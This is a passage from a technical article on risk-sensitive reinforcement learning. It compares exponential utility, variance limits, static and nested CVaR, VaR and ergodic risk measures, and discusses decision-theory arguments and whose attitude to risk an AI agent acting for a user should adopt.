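The experiments are hard to reconcile with such a large bias, but they don't rule it out. In a grid world with a cliff, the agent with risk aversion 0.01 kept furthest from the edge. Its final paths averaged 17.0 steps with a standard deviation of 1.63 across five training runs, while the risk-seeking agent always took 15. The model q takes the state as input but not the action, so the policy's own randomness counts towards H. A bonus on H would make the risk-averse agent wander more, which fits these results. However, a version of Borkar's Q-learning, which has no such bonus, showed the same pattern.

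In a diabetes simulator, the risk-averse agent kept an adult patient's blood glucose stable, while a risk-neutral soft actor-critic lowered it to a fatal level. In a test on American shares from 2021 to 2023, only the three risk-averse settings made money. The other four lost at least half of their starting capital, including the risk-neutral setting, which lost 90%. The setting chosen on 2020 data gained 22%, compared with 47% for a distributional actor-critic that used CVaR. The results for the most risk-averse setting are inconsistent, because it gained 46% but has a Sharpe ratio of −0.86, and returns that compound to a gain can't have a negative average. The gains and Sharpe ratios may have been averaged over training runs in different ways.

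### Choosing β or choosing a limit

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh acknowledge that actor-critic algorithms are much easier to design for exponential utility than for variance. They object that the designer must choose β, because they consider a limit on the variance more natural to specify. They don't think either formulation replaces the other.

They have a point when the requirement is about steadiness, such as a limit on how much journey times vary. For rare disasters, a variance limit is easy to state but hard to choose well, as shown by the limit of 50 that led to choosing C.

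Jonnalagadda and colleagues suggest setting β from data. They train a risk-neutral policy, measure the mean μ and variance σ² of its return, and use β = κ|μ|/σ², with κ at most 1 for a risk-averse agent. Under the two-term approximation, the score is then at most |μ|/2 below the mean. For C, κ = 1 gives β = 0.43 and an approximate score of 5.7, but the true score is −29.3. They also recommend checking the next two terms of the expansion, which would reveal the problem if the data included a disaster. If the data include no disaster, C's measured variance is zero and β is undefined.

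A designer can also set β by choosing the highest acceptable probability of a bad outcome in a specific gamble. Suppose the choice is between a certain 8 and a gamble that returns either 12 or −40. If the highest acceptable probability of −40 is 1%, β should be about 0.066; if it is 0.27%, β should be 0.1. This method requires no training data and directly uses the outcome the designer fears. As with λ, if all rewards are divided by ten, β must be multiplied by ten to keep the same preferences.

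## Risk over a whole run and risk at each step

Without discounting, an agent with exponential utility can score whole runs and still choose its actions one step at a time. An agent using CVaR has to choose between the two. If it applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole run, the plan it makes at the start may later stop being the best one by the same measure. If it applies CVaR at every step, it keeps to its plans but can become far more cautious than its designer intended.

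### A plan the agent abandons

A dynamic risk measure gives a score at each time step, based on what has happened by then. Suppose two plans give the same rewards up to some later step, and from then on the first scores at least as high as the second, whatever has happened in between. Time consistency requires the first plan to score at least as high now. An agent with a time-consistent measure never has to reverse its plan later.

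Static CVaR can violate this. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) shows this with a small decision tree. In a version with rewards instead of costs, a run returns 1 with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent reaches a fork and chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The agent maximises CVaR at α = 10%.

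| Choice at the fork | CVaR seen from the start | CVaR seen from the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |

If the agent plans to gamble, 1% of all runs return −2 and the rest return 1, so the worst 10% average 0.7. If it plans to take the sure 0, the worst 10% all return 0, so the gamble is the better plan. But once the agent is at the fork, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all −2, so an agent that recalculates will take the 0.

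### Irrational or only history-dependent?

One can call this irrational because the agent is worse off for having a choice. If it knows that it will recalculate, its CVaR from the start is 0 instead of 0.7, so it would give up as much as 0.7 of its return in every run to have the sure 0 removed from the fork. Its plan also depends on outcomes that can no longer happen. If the other 90% of runs returned −5 instead of 1, they would make up the whole worst 10%, and the agent would be indifferent at the fork.

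On the opposite view, the agent goes wrong only if it recalculates with the wrong objective. The 10% referred to all runs, and the runs that reach the fork are exactly the worst 10%. Within that group, the original objective is the plain mean, which is 0.7 for the gamble and 0 for the alternative. An agent that keeps track of how it reached the fork therefore has no reason to change its plan. Coache and colleagues call the result a precommitment strategy, because the agent fixes its later choices at the start.

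Which answer is more convincing depends partly on whether the other runs actually happen. If a company runs the same policy on 1,000 robots, about 900 of them get a return of 1, and gambling at the fork raises the average return of the worst 100. For a decision that someone makes only once, it is harder to say why outcomes that didn't occur should matter.

In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026), Shapiro and Li point out that whether a risk measure is time consistent depends on which measures score the later stages. The obvious choice is a set of later measures that combine to give the static one, but among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, this is possible only for the mean and the worst case. Even with the worst case, a plan that is optimal at the start can stop being optimal later. Suppose a coin toss gives 0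 on tails and a choice between 1 and 5 on heads. The worst outcome is 0 whichever choice is planned, so a plan to take the 1 is optimal before the toss but not after the coin lands on heads.

Shapiro and Li also show that time consistency is a weak requirement if one can choose the later measures freely. For a given policy, they construct measures that make it optimal at every stage, as long as no alternative has a better immediate reward in every outcome. Their method compares the policy with each alternative only in outcomes where the policy does at least as well. Policy C could pass such a comparison with A, because the comparison could leave out the runs that return −40. Time consistency alone is therefore not evidence that a policy is good.

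### Applying the measure at every step

Nested risk makes the agent score the future in the same way at every stage. The value of a state is

v(s) = ρ( R + γ v(S′) )

where ρ is a one-step risk measure, such as CVaR, applied to the next reward and the value of the next state. If ρ is the mean, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. Because ρ is monotone, a better continuation can never make the whole plan worse, so an agent can work backwards from the last step.

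Andrzej Ruszczyński showed in 2010 that time consistency essentially requires this form. Coache and Jaimungal restate the result in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2022). It needs only two conditions besides time consistency: a reward the agent already knows is counted at its actual value, and a stream of zero rewards is assigned a value of zero.

At the fork, a nested agent values the gamble at −2, which is worse than the sure 0, so it plans to take the 0 and does so. This consistency lowers its static CVaR from 0.7 to 0. The −2 comes from an outcome that occurs in only 1% of all runs, even though α is 10%, because the agent evaluates the worst tenth of the worst tenth.

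The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose each of 100 independent steps loses 1 with probability 0.5. The worst half of runs lose about 54 on average, so static CVaR at α = 50% is about −54. Nested CVaR is −100, because the worst half of outcomes at each step consists entirely of losses, so each step adds −1. The agent evaluates the run as if it were certain to lose at every step, although the probability of losing all 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. It would therefore accept a certain loss of 99 to avoid the run.

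A designer could choose a milder one-step measure, and a level of about 93% would bring the nested score back to −54. But with 10,000 steps, the one-step level that matches static CVaR at 50% is about 99.2%, so the right setting depends on the length of the run and how finely the designer divides it into steps. Rojas and Lee also note that nested measures are hard to interpret, whereas static ones are appealing because their meaning is easy to state.

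Nested CVaR isn't always the more cautious of the two. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a sure −1 or to a gamble that returns −10 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. At α = 50%, the gamble scores 6. The sure −1 is then the worse half of the coin toss, and the run has a nested score of −1. Static CVaR is −1.9 because the worst half of all runs includes the −10s. Nested CVaR can therefore overlook a disaster that happens in 5% of runs if it lies on a branch that otherwise looks good. (The entropic criterion doesn't have this problem, since a risk-averse agent's nested value never exceeds its static one.)

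### Learning nested risk by simulating extra transitions

A critic for nested CVaR has to learn the CVaR of R + γv(S′), but each visit to a state produces only one reward and one next state. The CVaR of a single number is that number, so a critic that averaged these targets would learn the mean.

Coache and Jaimungal solve this by simulating more transitions from each state that the agent visits:

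1. Simulate full runs of the current policy.
2. From every state in those runs, simulate M further transitions and calculate the one-step risk from them.
3. Train the critic to predict these risks, using squared error.
4. Keep the critic fixed and use it to update the actor.

For nested CVaR without discounting, the actor's gradient is

∇v(s) = E_Q[ (R + v(S′) − z) ∇log π(A|s) + ∇v(S′) ]

Here z is the VaR of R + v(S′), and Q is the pessimistic distribution, taken from the dual representation, that keeps only the worst share α of transitions. The first term improves the current action, and the second carries improvements back from later states. Tamar and colleagues had covered coherent measures and policies that stay the same over time. Coache and Jaimungal extended the approach to convex measures and to policies that can change from step to step. They applied it to trading, hedging and a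 robot avoiding obstacles.

The extra simulations take a lot of computation. With 1,000 runs of five steps and M = 100, the agent needs 500,000 more transitions to evaluate the 5,000 states it visited. At α = 10%, each estimate still depends on just 10 of its 100 transitions. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state, so it can't learn directly from market data or patients' records.

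### Learning from single transitions

The later method by Coache and colleagues avoids the extra simulations by using the joint loss for VaR and CVaR. (Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if it has such a loss.) The critic therefore has two outputs, an estimate z of VaR and an estimate e of CVaR. The second network learns the gap between z and e and can't output a negative number, so e never exceeds z.

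Let x = R + γv(S′) be the result of one transition, and let C be a constant larger than the size of any return. With returns as rewards, and leaving out a term that the critic can't affect, their loss is

log(C − e) + [ e − z + (1/α) max(z − x, 0) ] / (C − e)

The part after e in the brackets is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR with its sign reversed. For a fixed z, each transition pulls e towards

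z − (1/α) max(z − x, 0)

Suppose α = 10%, z = 5 and e = 3. A transition with x = 6 moves e up towards 5, while one with x = 4 moves it down towards −5. These targets average to the CVaR once z has settled at the VaR. The same approach works for a weighted average of several CVaRs, with one more output for each additional level. Expectiles have their own loss, so a nested expectile needs only one output.

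Coache and colleagues prove that sufficiently large networks can represent the nested values as accurately as desired, but the result doesn't guarantee that training will find such networks. Errors also build up because each step's estimate depends on the estimates for later steps.

Most of the actor's data still goes unused because only transitions below z affect it. Coache and colleagues therefore multiply the batch size by 1/α, which means ten times as many runs at α = 10%. They also leave out the ∇v(S′) term. Without it, the actor still learns in later states, but each state is weighted by how often runs visit it rather than by how much it contributes to the risk at the start.

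Coache and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated asset whose price tends to return to its mean. Both methods learned similar trading policies, except at extreme prices, and the new one took about half as long to train. They acknowledge that the comparison wasn't exhaustive. Differences in code and in the number of extra transitions could have affected the timings.

In a portfolio test, the agent divided its money between three assets with expected returns of 3%, 6% and 9% and volatilities of 6%, 12% and 18%. As α fell, it shifted money towards the least volatile one. But when prices tended to return to a mean, greater caution narrowed the spread of final profits without improving the worst ones. Coache and colleagues say this was because the agent had to keep all its money in risky assets, and adding a riskless asset did reduce the losses. Their objective may also have contributed,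 since nested CVaR doesn't directly measure the tail of the final profit.

### A popular shortcut for static CVaR

Another line of work kept the static objective and looked for a way to plan it step by step. It starts from a formula that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved. Let p_s be the probability that a run passes through state s at some step, and let q_s be the share of the worst runs that come from there. Then

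CVaR_α(G) = min over q of Σ q_s CVaR_{αq_s/p_s}(G | s), with αq_s ≤ p_s

For example, suppose that 20% of runs pass through s, and that these include half of the worst 10% of all runs. That half is 5% of all runs, which makes it the worst 25% of the runs through s, so the agent should apply CVaR at 25% there. The minimum is over all ways of dividing the worst runs between states.

In 2015, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone turned this formula into a dynamic program whose state includes the current risk level. According to Hau and colleagues, the method appealed to others because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the accumulated reward can be any number, and because one solution seemed to give the best policy for every α at once. Other researchers used it for safety analysis and for planning the motion of automated vehicles, developed a faster version, and extended it to agents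 that are uncertain about their environment. Researchers generally accepted that the program would find the best policy if its grid of risk levels was fine enough.

In 2023, Hau and colleagues proved that this is false, using a counterexample with one decision and α = 50%. A run starts in one of two equally likely states. In state 2, the run always returns 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a risky action that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

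With the risky action, the worst half of all runs is the 20% that return −50 plus another 30% that return 10, so CVaR is −14. With the safe action, it is 0. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the program gives 4. The table shows the sum in the formula for different values of q₁, the share of the worst half that comes from state 1.

| q₁ | Risky action | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
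| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A policy's true CVaR is the lowest number in its column, which is −14 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. But the program first takes the better action in each row and then takes the lowest result, which is 4. In effect, this lets the agent choose its action after learning which runs will make up the worst half. A real agent has to choose first, and its choice determines which runs those are. A finer grid doesn't fix this, because it only adds rows to the table.

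The error can also lead to a bad policy. In another example by Hau and colleagues, again at α = 50%, the program calculates a CVaR of 100 but chooses an action whose true CVaR is 0, although a third action would have achieved 50. They show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and that the problem can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

Pflug and Pichler's formula itself is correct. If the policy is fixed, there is only one column, and its minimum is the policy's CVaR. An agent can therefore use the formula to evaluate a policy but not to find the best one. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the mistake went unnoticed.

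Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed a similar formula for EVaR in 2022, but it fails even when the policy is fixed. For a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 75%, it gives 0.33, but the correct EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues give a corrected version that works for evaluating a fixed policy, but it can't reliably find the best policy either.

### Why VaR and accumulated reward still work

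VaR also has a formula based on risk levels, and dynamic programming with it does find the best policy. Here α limits the share of runs that may return less than z, and the agent divides that share between states to make z as high as possible. In Hau and colleagues' first example, with α = 30% and z = 10, the risky action returns less than 10 in 40% of the runs that start in state 1. Those are 20% of all runs, which is within the limit. With the safe action, half of all runs return 0, so its VaR is 0.

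The agent therefore maximises over both its actions and the division of the budget, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. With CVaR, the agent maximises over actions while the formula minimises over the division of the budget, and changing the order of these two operations can change the answer.

Another advantage of VaR, according to Shapiro and Li, is that a few false observations can't move it far. Suppose one record in 1,000 of A's returns wrongly shows −1,000,000 instead of 8. The 5% VaR is still 8, but the 5% CVaR falls to about −20,000. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, all coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns have this weakness. The mean has it too. This is a good reason to check extreme records before training. But if the −1,000,000 is real, VaR doesn't reflect it, just as it doesn't reflect C's −40.

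An agent that wants the best static CVaR can instead track its accumulated reward, as in the CVaR actor-critic. That method maximises over both the threshold z and the policy, and the order of the two maximisations again doesn't matter. In the first counterexample, the highest score over all thresholds is −14 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so the agent correctly chooses the safe action. Hau and colleagues confirm that their result doesn't affect these methods. But accumulated reward can take any value, so a planner must still approximate it with a grid or a neural network. This also causes an error, but a finer approximation can reduce it.

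### Tasks that never end

An agent may also have to operate indefinitely while its environment or its designer's attitude to risk changes. Rojas and Lee argue that neither static nor nested measures suit this setting. They propose requiring that the agent can calculate its risk from a finite memory, and that new observations can influence its assessments and behaviour for as long as it runs. A static measure of an endless run would need unlimited memory, while one with a fixed end date would leave out everything that happens afterwards.

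Their argument against nested measures is weaker. They say that time consistency prevents future observations from changing how risky one outcome looks compared with another. But time consistency only constrains today's ranking when one plan will score at least as high in every case. If new information could favour either plan, the agent can still change its mind. The ordinary mean is a nested measure, and an agent that maximises it still responds to new observations. A nested measure does assume that the agent knows how it will assess risk later, which may be a problem if the designer intends to change α.

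Rojas and Lee's alternative is an ergodic risk measure, a series of scores that doesn't strictly enforce time consistency. The agent can calculate each score accurately from a finite stretch of recent experience. Their main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's reward. For a fixed policy, this average converges if the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started.

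They tested it in a task with two states, where the agent chooses which state to enter at every step. One state has the higher mean reward and the other has the higher CVaR. In 50 training runs, the agent first learned to stay in the state with the higher mean, then switched when the experimenters lowered α from nearly 1 to nearly 0. In another test, they kept α fixed and changed the rewards, and the agent again found the state with the higher CVaR.

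These tests show that the agent can adapt, but only in a very simple task. Like per-step variance, the measure also ignores how rewards add up over time. Suppose one policy's reward switches between 0 and 1 with probability 0.5 at each step, while another's switches with probability 0.01. Both rewards are 0 half the time, so the two policies have the same long-run CVaR per step. But a spell without reward lasts two steps on average under the first policy and 100 under the second, which could matter a great deal to an agent with limited reserves.

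## The arguments over which criterion an agent should optimise

The five main criteria rank the four invented policies in five different ways, and B, C and D each come first at least once.

| Policy | Mean | Mean − 0.1 × variance | VaR, 5% | CVaR, 5% | Entropic, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B: 12, rarely 0 | 10.8 | 9.50 | 0 | 0 | 9.91 |
| C: 12, very rarely −40 | 11.48 | 8.80 | 12 | 1.6 | 1.69 |
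| D: 9, sometimes 40 | 12.1 | 3.45 | 9 | 9 | 10.00 |
| Ranking | D, C, B, A | B, C, A, D | C, D, A, B | D, A, C, B | D, B, A, C |

Every column uses the same probabilities, so more data wouldn't settle which criterion to use. Some people argue for deriving the criterion from axioms of rational choice, and others for adapting the axioms of finance to robots, fitting the criterion to each problem, or taking it from the person the agent works for.

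### Expected utility and the independence axiom

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, it acts as if it maximises the average of some utility function. Three of the axioms require that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences don't form a cycle, and that a tiny change in probabilities can't reverse a strict preference. The fourth, independence, is more controversial. It requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. The usual justification is that the two gambles differ only if Z doesn't happen, and then the choice is between X and Y.

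In expected utility theory, an agent can be averse to risk only because its utility function is curved. The mean fits the theory with a linear utility function, and the entropic criterion fits it with an exponential one. Mean-variance, VaR and CVaR violate the independence axiom, so a strict expected-utility theorist regards them as mistakes.

For example, suppose a run returns 100 with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent gets the return of either A or C. Taken alone, A has a 5% CVaR of 8 and C has one of 1.6. Over the whole run, the plan to take A still has a CVaR of 8, but the plan to take C has one of 10.96, because C's disaster makes up 2% of the worst 5% of runs instead of 20%. Adding the same chance of 100 to both options therefore reverses their ranking.

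According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), critics argue that agents who violate independence will act inconsistently over time and refuse free information. The agent here does both. If it learns that it has missed the 100 before it chooses, and then chooses by CVaR, it takes A, so it would give up as much as 2.96 in every run to avoid finding out. An agent that sticks to its original plan avoids the problem, as with static CVaR in general.

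The disagreement is narrower than it looks. As return capping showed, a policy with the best CVaR also maximises the mean of the return capped at the right level. That mean is an expected utility whose utility function is flat above the cap. However, expected utility theory does not allow the utility function to depend on which policies are available, and the right cap does depend on this. It is 9 for the four policies, but would be 8 if D were unavailable.

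### The Allais choices

Most people violate independence too. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that shows how:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing | $1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing |
| Second | $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, otherwise nothing | $1 million for certain |

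Most people take option 1 in the first choice and option 2 in the second. Let u be the utility function, with u(0) = 0 and money in millions. The first choice then implies that 0.10 u(5) is more than 0.11 u(1). The second implies that u(1) is more than 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5), so 0.11 u(1) is more than 0.10 u(5). No utility function satisfies both inequalities, however curved it is.

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes are described incompletely. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain million involves regret, so it is worse than getting nothing in the first choice. Critics worry that such redescription can make any preference look rational, so that no preference could count as evidence against the theory. The reply is also weaker for a programmed agent, because its reward includes regret only if a designer adds it.

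The philosopher Lara Buchak gives up independence instead. In her rank-dependent theory, the weight of an outcome depends on its position among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. With outcomes ordered from worst, x₁, to best, the value of a gamble X is

u(x₁) + Σ r( P(X ≥ xᵢ) ) [ u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁) ]

where the sum starts at the second-worst outcome. The agent counts the worst outcome in full and then adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent has a convex r, such as p³, which gives little weight to improvements that happen only rarely.

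With r(p) = p³ and utility equal to money in millions of dollars, the certain million scores 1 and its alternative 0.974. In the first choice, the chance of $5 million scores 0.005 and the chance of $1 million 0.0013. The theory therefore allows both of the usual choices. With this r, the score is also the average of the worst result in three independent tries. CVaR and all other spectral measures belong to the same family, so Buchak's theory offers a philosophical defence of them.

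Buchak, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, uses two coffee drinkers to separate two reasons for caution. One can't tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but cares a lot about being sure of at least one. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, and expected utility theory assigns both the same curved utility function, even though only the first drinker gets less out of a second cup. Likewise, a designer whose reward is already a good measure of value may want an agent to be cautious without claiming that high returns are worth less than they appear.

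Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that representing all caution by the curvature of the utility function has another problem. An expected-utility maximiser that refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. For example, an agent using the entropic criterion with β = 0.001 per dollar narrowly refuses the first bet. In the second, the loss alone contributes ½ exp(1) = 1.36 to the average of exp(−βX), which the agent minimises. Declining gives a value of 1, so no prize is large enough for the agent to accept.

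A utility function can avoid Rabin's result if the agent's risk aversion falls as its wealth grows, because the agent will accept the small bet once it is rich enough. Exponential utility can't avoid it, because the agent's choices don't depend on its wealth. The result is therefore a stronger objection to using the same β for small and large stakes than to expected utility as a whole.

### Many small bets

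Many people argue that an agent that acts thousands of times can ignore risk because good and bad luck cancel out. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), described a colleague who refused a bet on a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100 but offered to take 100 such bets. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser can't accept the series of 100 bets if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series. After 99 tosses, it would refuse the hundredth, however the others had turned out. A series of 100 is therefore worse than a series of 99, which is worse than a series of 98, and so on down to no bets at all. The chance of a loss shrinks as the series gets longer, but the largest possible loss grows, reaching $10,000 after 100 tosses.

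The entropic criterion always meets Samuelson's condition, and the scores of independent runs add up. At β = 0.1, a series of 100 runs of C scores 169, against 800 for A, even though C would earn less than A in only about one in 120,000 such series. Under CVaR at the 5% level, by contrast, the total of 100 runs of C scores about 1,021, so an agent that prefers A for a single run prefers C for the series. A designer who uses CVaR must therefore decide what counts as one run.

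Samuelson acknowledged that a long series can be worth taking if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth. He also distinguished adding more bets from dividing one bet into smaller ones. If the colleague had asked for 100 tosses at $2 against $1, any expected-utility maximiser would accept once the stakes were small enough, because a smooth utility function is almost straight over a short range. Similarly, 100 runs of C at a hundredth of the stakes score 11.47 under the entropic criterion, just below the mean of 11.48.

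The case for risk neutrality is therefore good when the bets are small and independent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) suggests that automation could make this case apply more widely. Many people would refuse one coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but might accept 100, and an automated agent may face many such choices. (The bet wins $125 on average, not the $250 given in the paper.) But 100 copies of a robot can all fail for the same reason, and a robot that wrecks itself early can't take the later bets that were supposed to make up for the loss.

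### Axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, start from money instead of utility. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires the owner of a robot to deposit enough to cover the costs it may cause. The risk measure sets the size of the deposit. They assume that all costs are in money, and argue that any sensible agency would follow the four coherence axioms from finance and two more:

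- **Comonotone additivity:** if two returns always rise and fall together, the score of their sum is the sum of their scores. A second robot that fails whenever the first one does offers no protection.
- **Law invariance:** two returns with the same distribution have the same score.

Only the spectral measures, which range from the mean to the worst case, satisfy all six axioms. VaR fails only subadditivity, mean-semideviation fails only comonotone additivity, and the entropic criterion fails subadditivity, comonotone additivity and positive homogeneity. Majumdar and Pavone say that mean-variance satisfies only law invariance, but it is also translation invariant, because adding a sure amount doesn't change the variance.

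They object to VaR because it ignores the size of rare losses, as policy C illustrates. The argument against the entropic criterion is less convincing. Suppose two robots run policy C and always fail together, so their combined return is 24 or −80. The 5% CVaR of the total is 3.2, exactly twice the score for one robot. The entropic score at β = 0.1 falls from 1.7 for one robot to −34 for the pair. A large insurer might reasonably treat the double loss as twice the single one. For a small company that could survive losing one robot but not two, the double loss is far more than twice as bad, and a measure that satisfies all six axioms can't reflect this unless the designer builds the extra harm into the returns.

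Majumdar and Pavone themselves question subadditivity and comonotone additivity in low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning its torso and another for looking away from a target. Since it can't do one task without the other, it is unclear what it would mean to compare the separate risks of these costs with their combined risk. They ask whether designers should drop or replace both axioms in such cases.

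The mean is the only criterion that satisfies all six of these axioms and those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies translation invariance only if its utility function is linear or exponential, and positive homogeneity rules out the exponential one. A risk-averse agent must therefore violate at least one axiom that some people consider a requirement of rationality.

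Majumdar and Pavone would give up independence. They warn that building caution into the cost function can turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot act irrationally. For tasks with many steps, they recommend a nested measure because it is time-consistent. Their axioms don't determine how cautious an agent should be either. The worst-case measure satisfies all six, but they reject it as a general standard because a car whose only goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. They suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the same kind of task.

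### Different criteria for different problems

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh advise against seeking a single best formulation for every problem. One defence of this advice is that designers worry about different things. Road users may want steady journey times, a bank needs enough capital to survive a bad year, and a robot's owner may care mostly about not wrecking it. No single criterion measures all these things equally well, so the choice should depend on the problem.

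Majumdar and Pavone, who advocate axioms for risk measures, still say that optimising the mean is justifiable when costs have no long tail, as is optimising the worst case when a low-level controller has to follow a set path.

Pluralism risks letting a designer pick the criterion after seeing the results. Three of the four policies, including C, rank first in at least one column of the table, so a team that already favours C can adopt VaR and call its choice risk-sensitive. Pluralism is useful only if the designer can say in advance which features of a problem call for which criterion. For example, variance is suitable only if an unusually high return is unwelcome. VaR is suitable only if all returns below the threshold are about equally bad, as when all that matters is whether a robot hits an obstacle.

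A designer can also combine criteria. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the highest mean. A policy that returned 8 half the time and 20 otherwise would have the same 5% CVaR as A, but a mean of 14. Using the mean only to break ties does not worsen CVaR, so it is hard to object to.

### Whose attitude to risk?

All these arguments assume that the designer chooses the criterion. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether an agent that acts for someone else should instead adopt that person's attitude to risk. They use the philosopher Johanna Thoma's distinction between deferring to the user, following a fixed standard whoever the user is, and adopting any reasonable attitude, including the developer's.

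The case for deference starts from the fact that people with the same beliefs and values can reasonably choose differently. Two diners may both prefer a popular restaurant to a dull one, but only one of them may accept a 50% chance of getting no table. An assistant that books for a diner acts in that person's name, so it should choose as they would. Rigter similarly suggests, in his medical example, that the best approach may be to let each patient choose a treatment in light of the risks.

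The strength of this case depends on why people care about risk. A financial adviser might secretly gamble your retirement savings and win, leaving you slightly richer than a safe investment would have. You have lost nothing if caution is only a means to having money, but if you also object to having your savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed you despite the profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the second view supports deference, while the first leaves more room for an expert's judgement.

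The main objection to deferring to users' attitudes to risk is that those attitudes can be reckless or self-defeating. A car shouldn't drive 30 miles per hour over the limit just because its owner would, since other people bear much of the risk. Users can also harm themselves by being too cautious. Someone who always chooses the safest investment is very likely to retire with much less money, which may be the outcome they feared most. A defender of deference can reply that developers need only limit what users may choose, but the investor makes no extreme choice that a limit could block. An agent that defers must also still decide which of the user's conflicting preferences to follow.

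If the agent doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable one. A driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this reasoning counts exposure to a loss as worse than missing a gain, which already assumes a strong aversion to risk. The seatbelt case is convincing because the possible loss is severe and the delay trivial. It gives much less support for choosing A over B, where caution lowers the average return by 2.8 and the bad outcome is only a return of zero.

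They lean towards offering users a menu of agents with fixed risk profiles, similar to pension funds. In one hypothetical comparison for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44%. Users can understand such a record without knowing what α means, and developers can leave out profiles they consider reckless. A menu works less well for an agent that writes emails or negotiates in someone's name, because other people will take its choices to be the user's own. OpenAI, which would gain from a workable division of responsibility, funded the research.

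### Setting α, β or c

Few people have a view about β, but a designer can choose a criterion and its parameter from judgements about concrete outcomes. Suppose the designer considers D better than A and B better than C. No penalty weight λ or variance limit c fits both judgements. CVaR fits them if α is below about 4.3%, VaR if α is below 1%, and the entropic criterion if β is above about 0.035. If the designer also considers B better than A, CVaR and VaR no longer fit at those levels, because they give B a score of 0. The entropic criterion still fits for β between about 0.035 and 0.23. So does a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, such as 0.8 times the mean plus 0.2 times the 1% CVaR.

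This approach relies on stable judgements. The studies that Clatterbuck and colleagues review suggest that people's choices between lotteries are often unstable. In a standard test by Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002), people make ten choices between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rises from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of people were risk-averse, and 6% to 15% were risk-seeking.

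Turning such answers into a parameter can produce absurd results. Under exponential utility, someone who switches after six safe choices has a β between about 0.30 and 0.52 per dollar. Even at the lower value, that person would refuse a coin toss that could lose $2.50, whatever the prize. The choices are sensible, but an agent that used this β for larger sums would hardly ever take a risk.

Stakes also change people's answers. Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious as real payoffs rose, but not when the payoffs were hypothetical. Hans Binswanger had found a similar pattern in 1980 among Indian farmers, who faced real prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. In a later review, Holt and Laury reported that even the ranking of people by risk aversion changes from one test to another. An agent that learned β from a short quiz about hypothetical payoffs might therefore misjudge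 both how cautious the user is and how the user compares with other people.

Simpler questions work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. Willingness to take risks in different areas of life, such as health, driving and finance, had correlations of about 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation. The remaining variation is large enough that an agent shouldn't assume that someone who risks missing a flight will also take risks with a pension.

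Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using this question to sort users into five groups and adjusting each agent within its own area of work. A travel assistant might send the most cautious group to the airport six hours before an international flight and the least cautious group one hour before. But an answer of 3 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular α or β, so the developer must still decide how much average return to give up on a cautious user's behalf.

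## What risk aversion protects against when a learned policy is deployed

A designer who has chosen a criterion still has to train the agent on a simulator or on past records, and the real world may differ from both. A policy that did well in training can then fail for four reasons:

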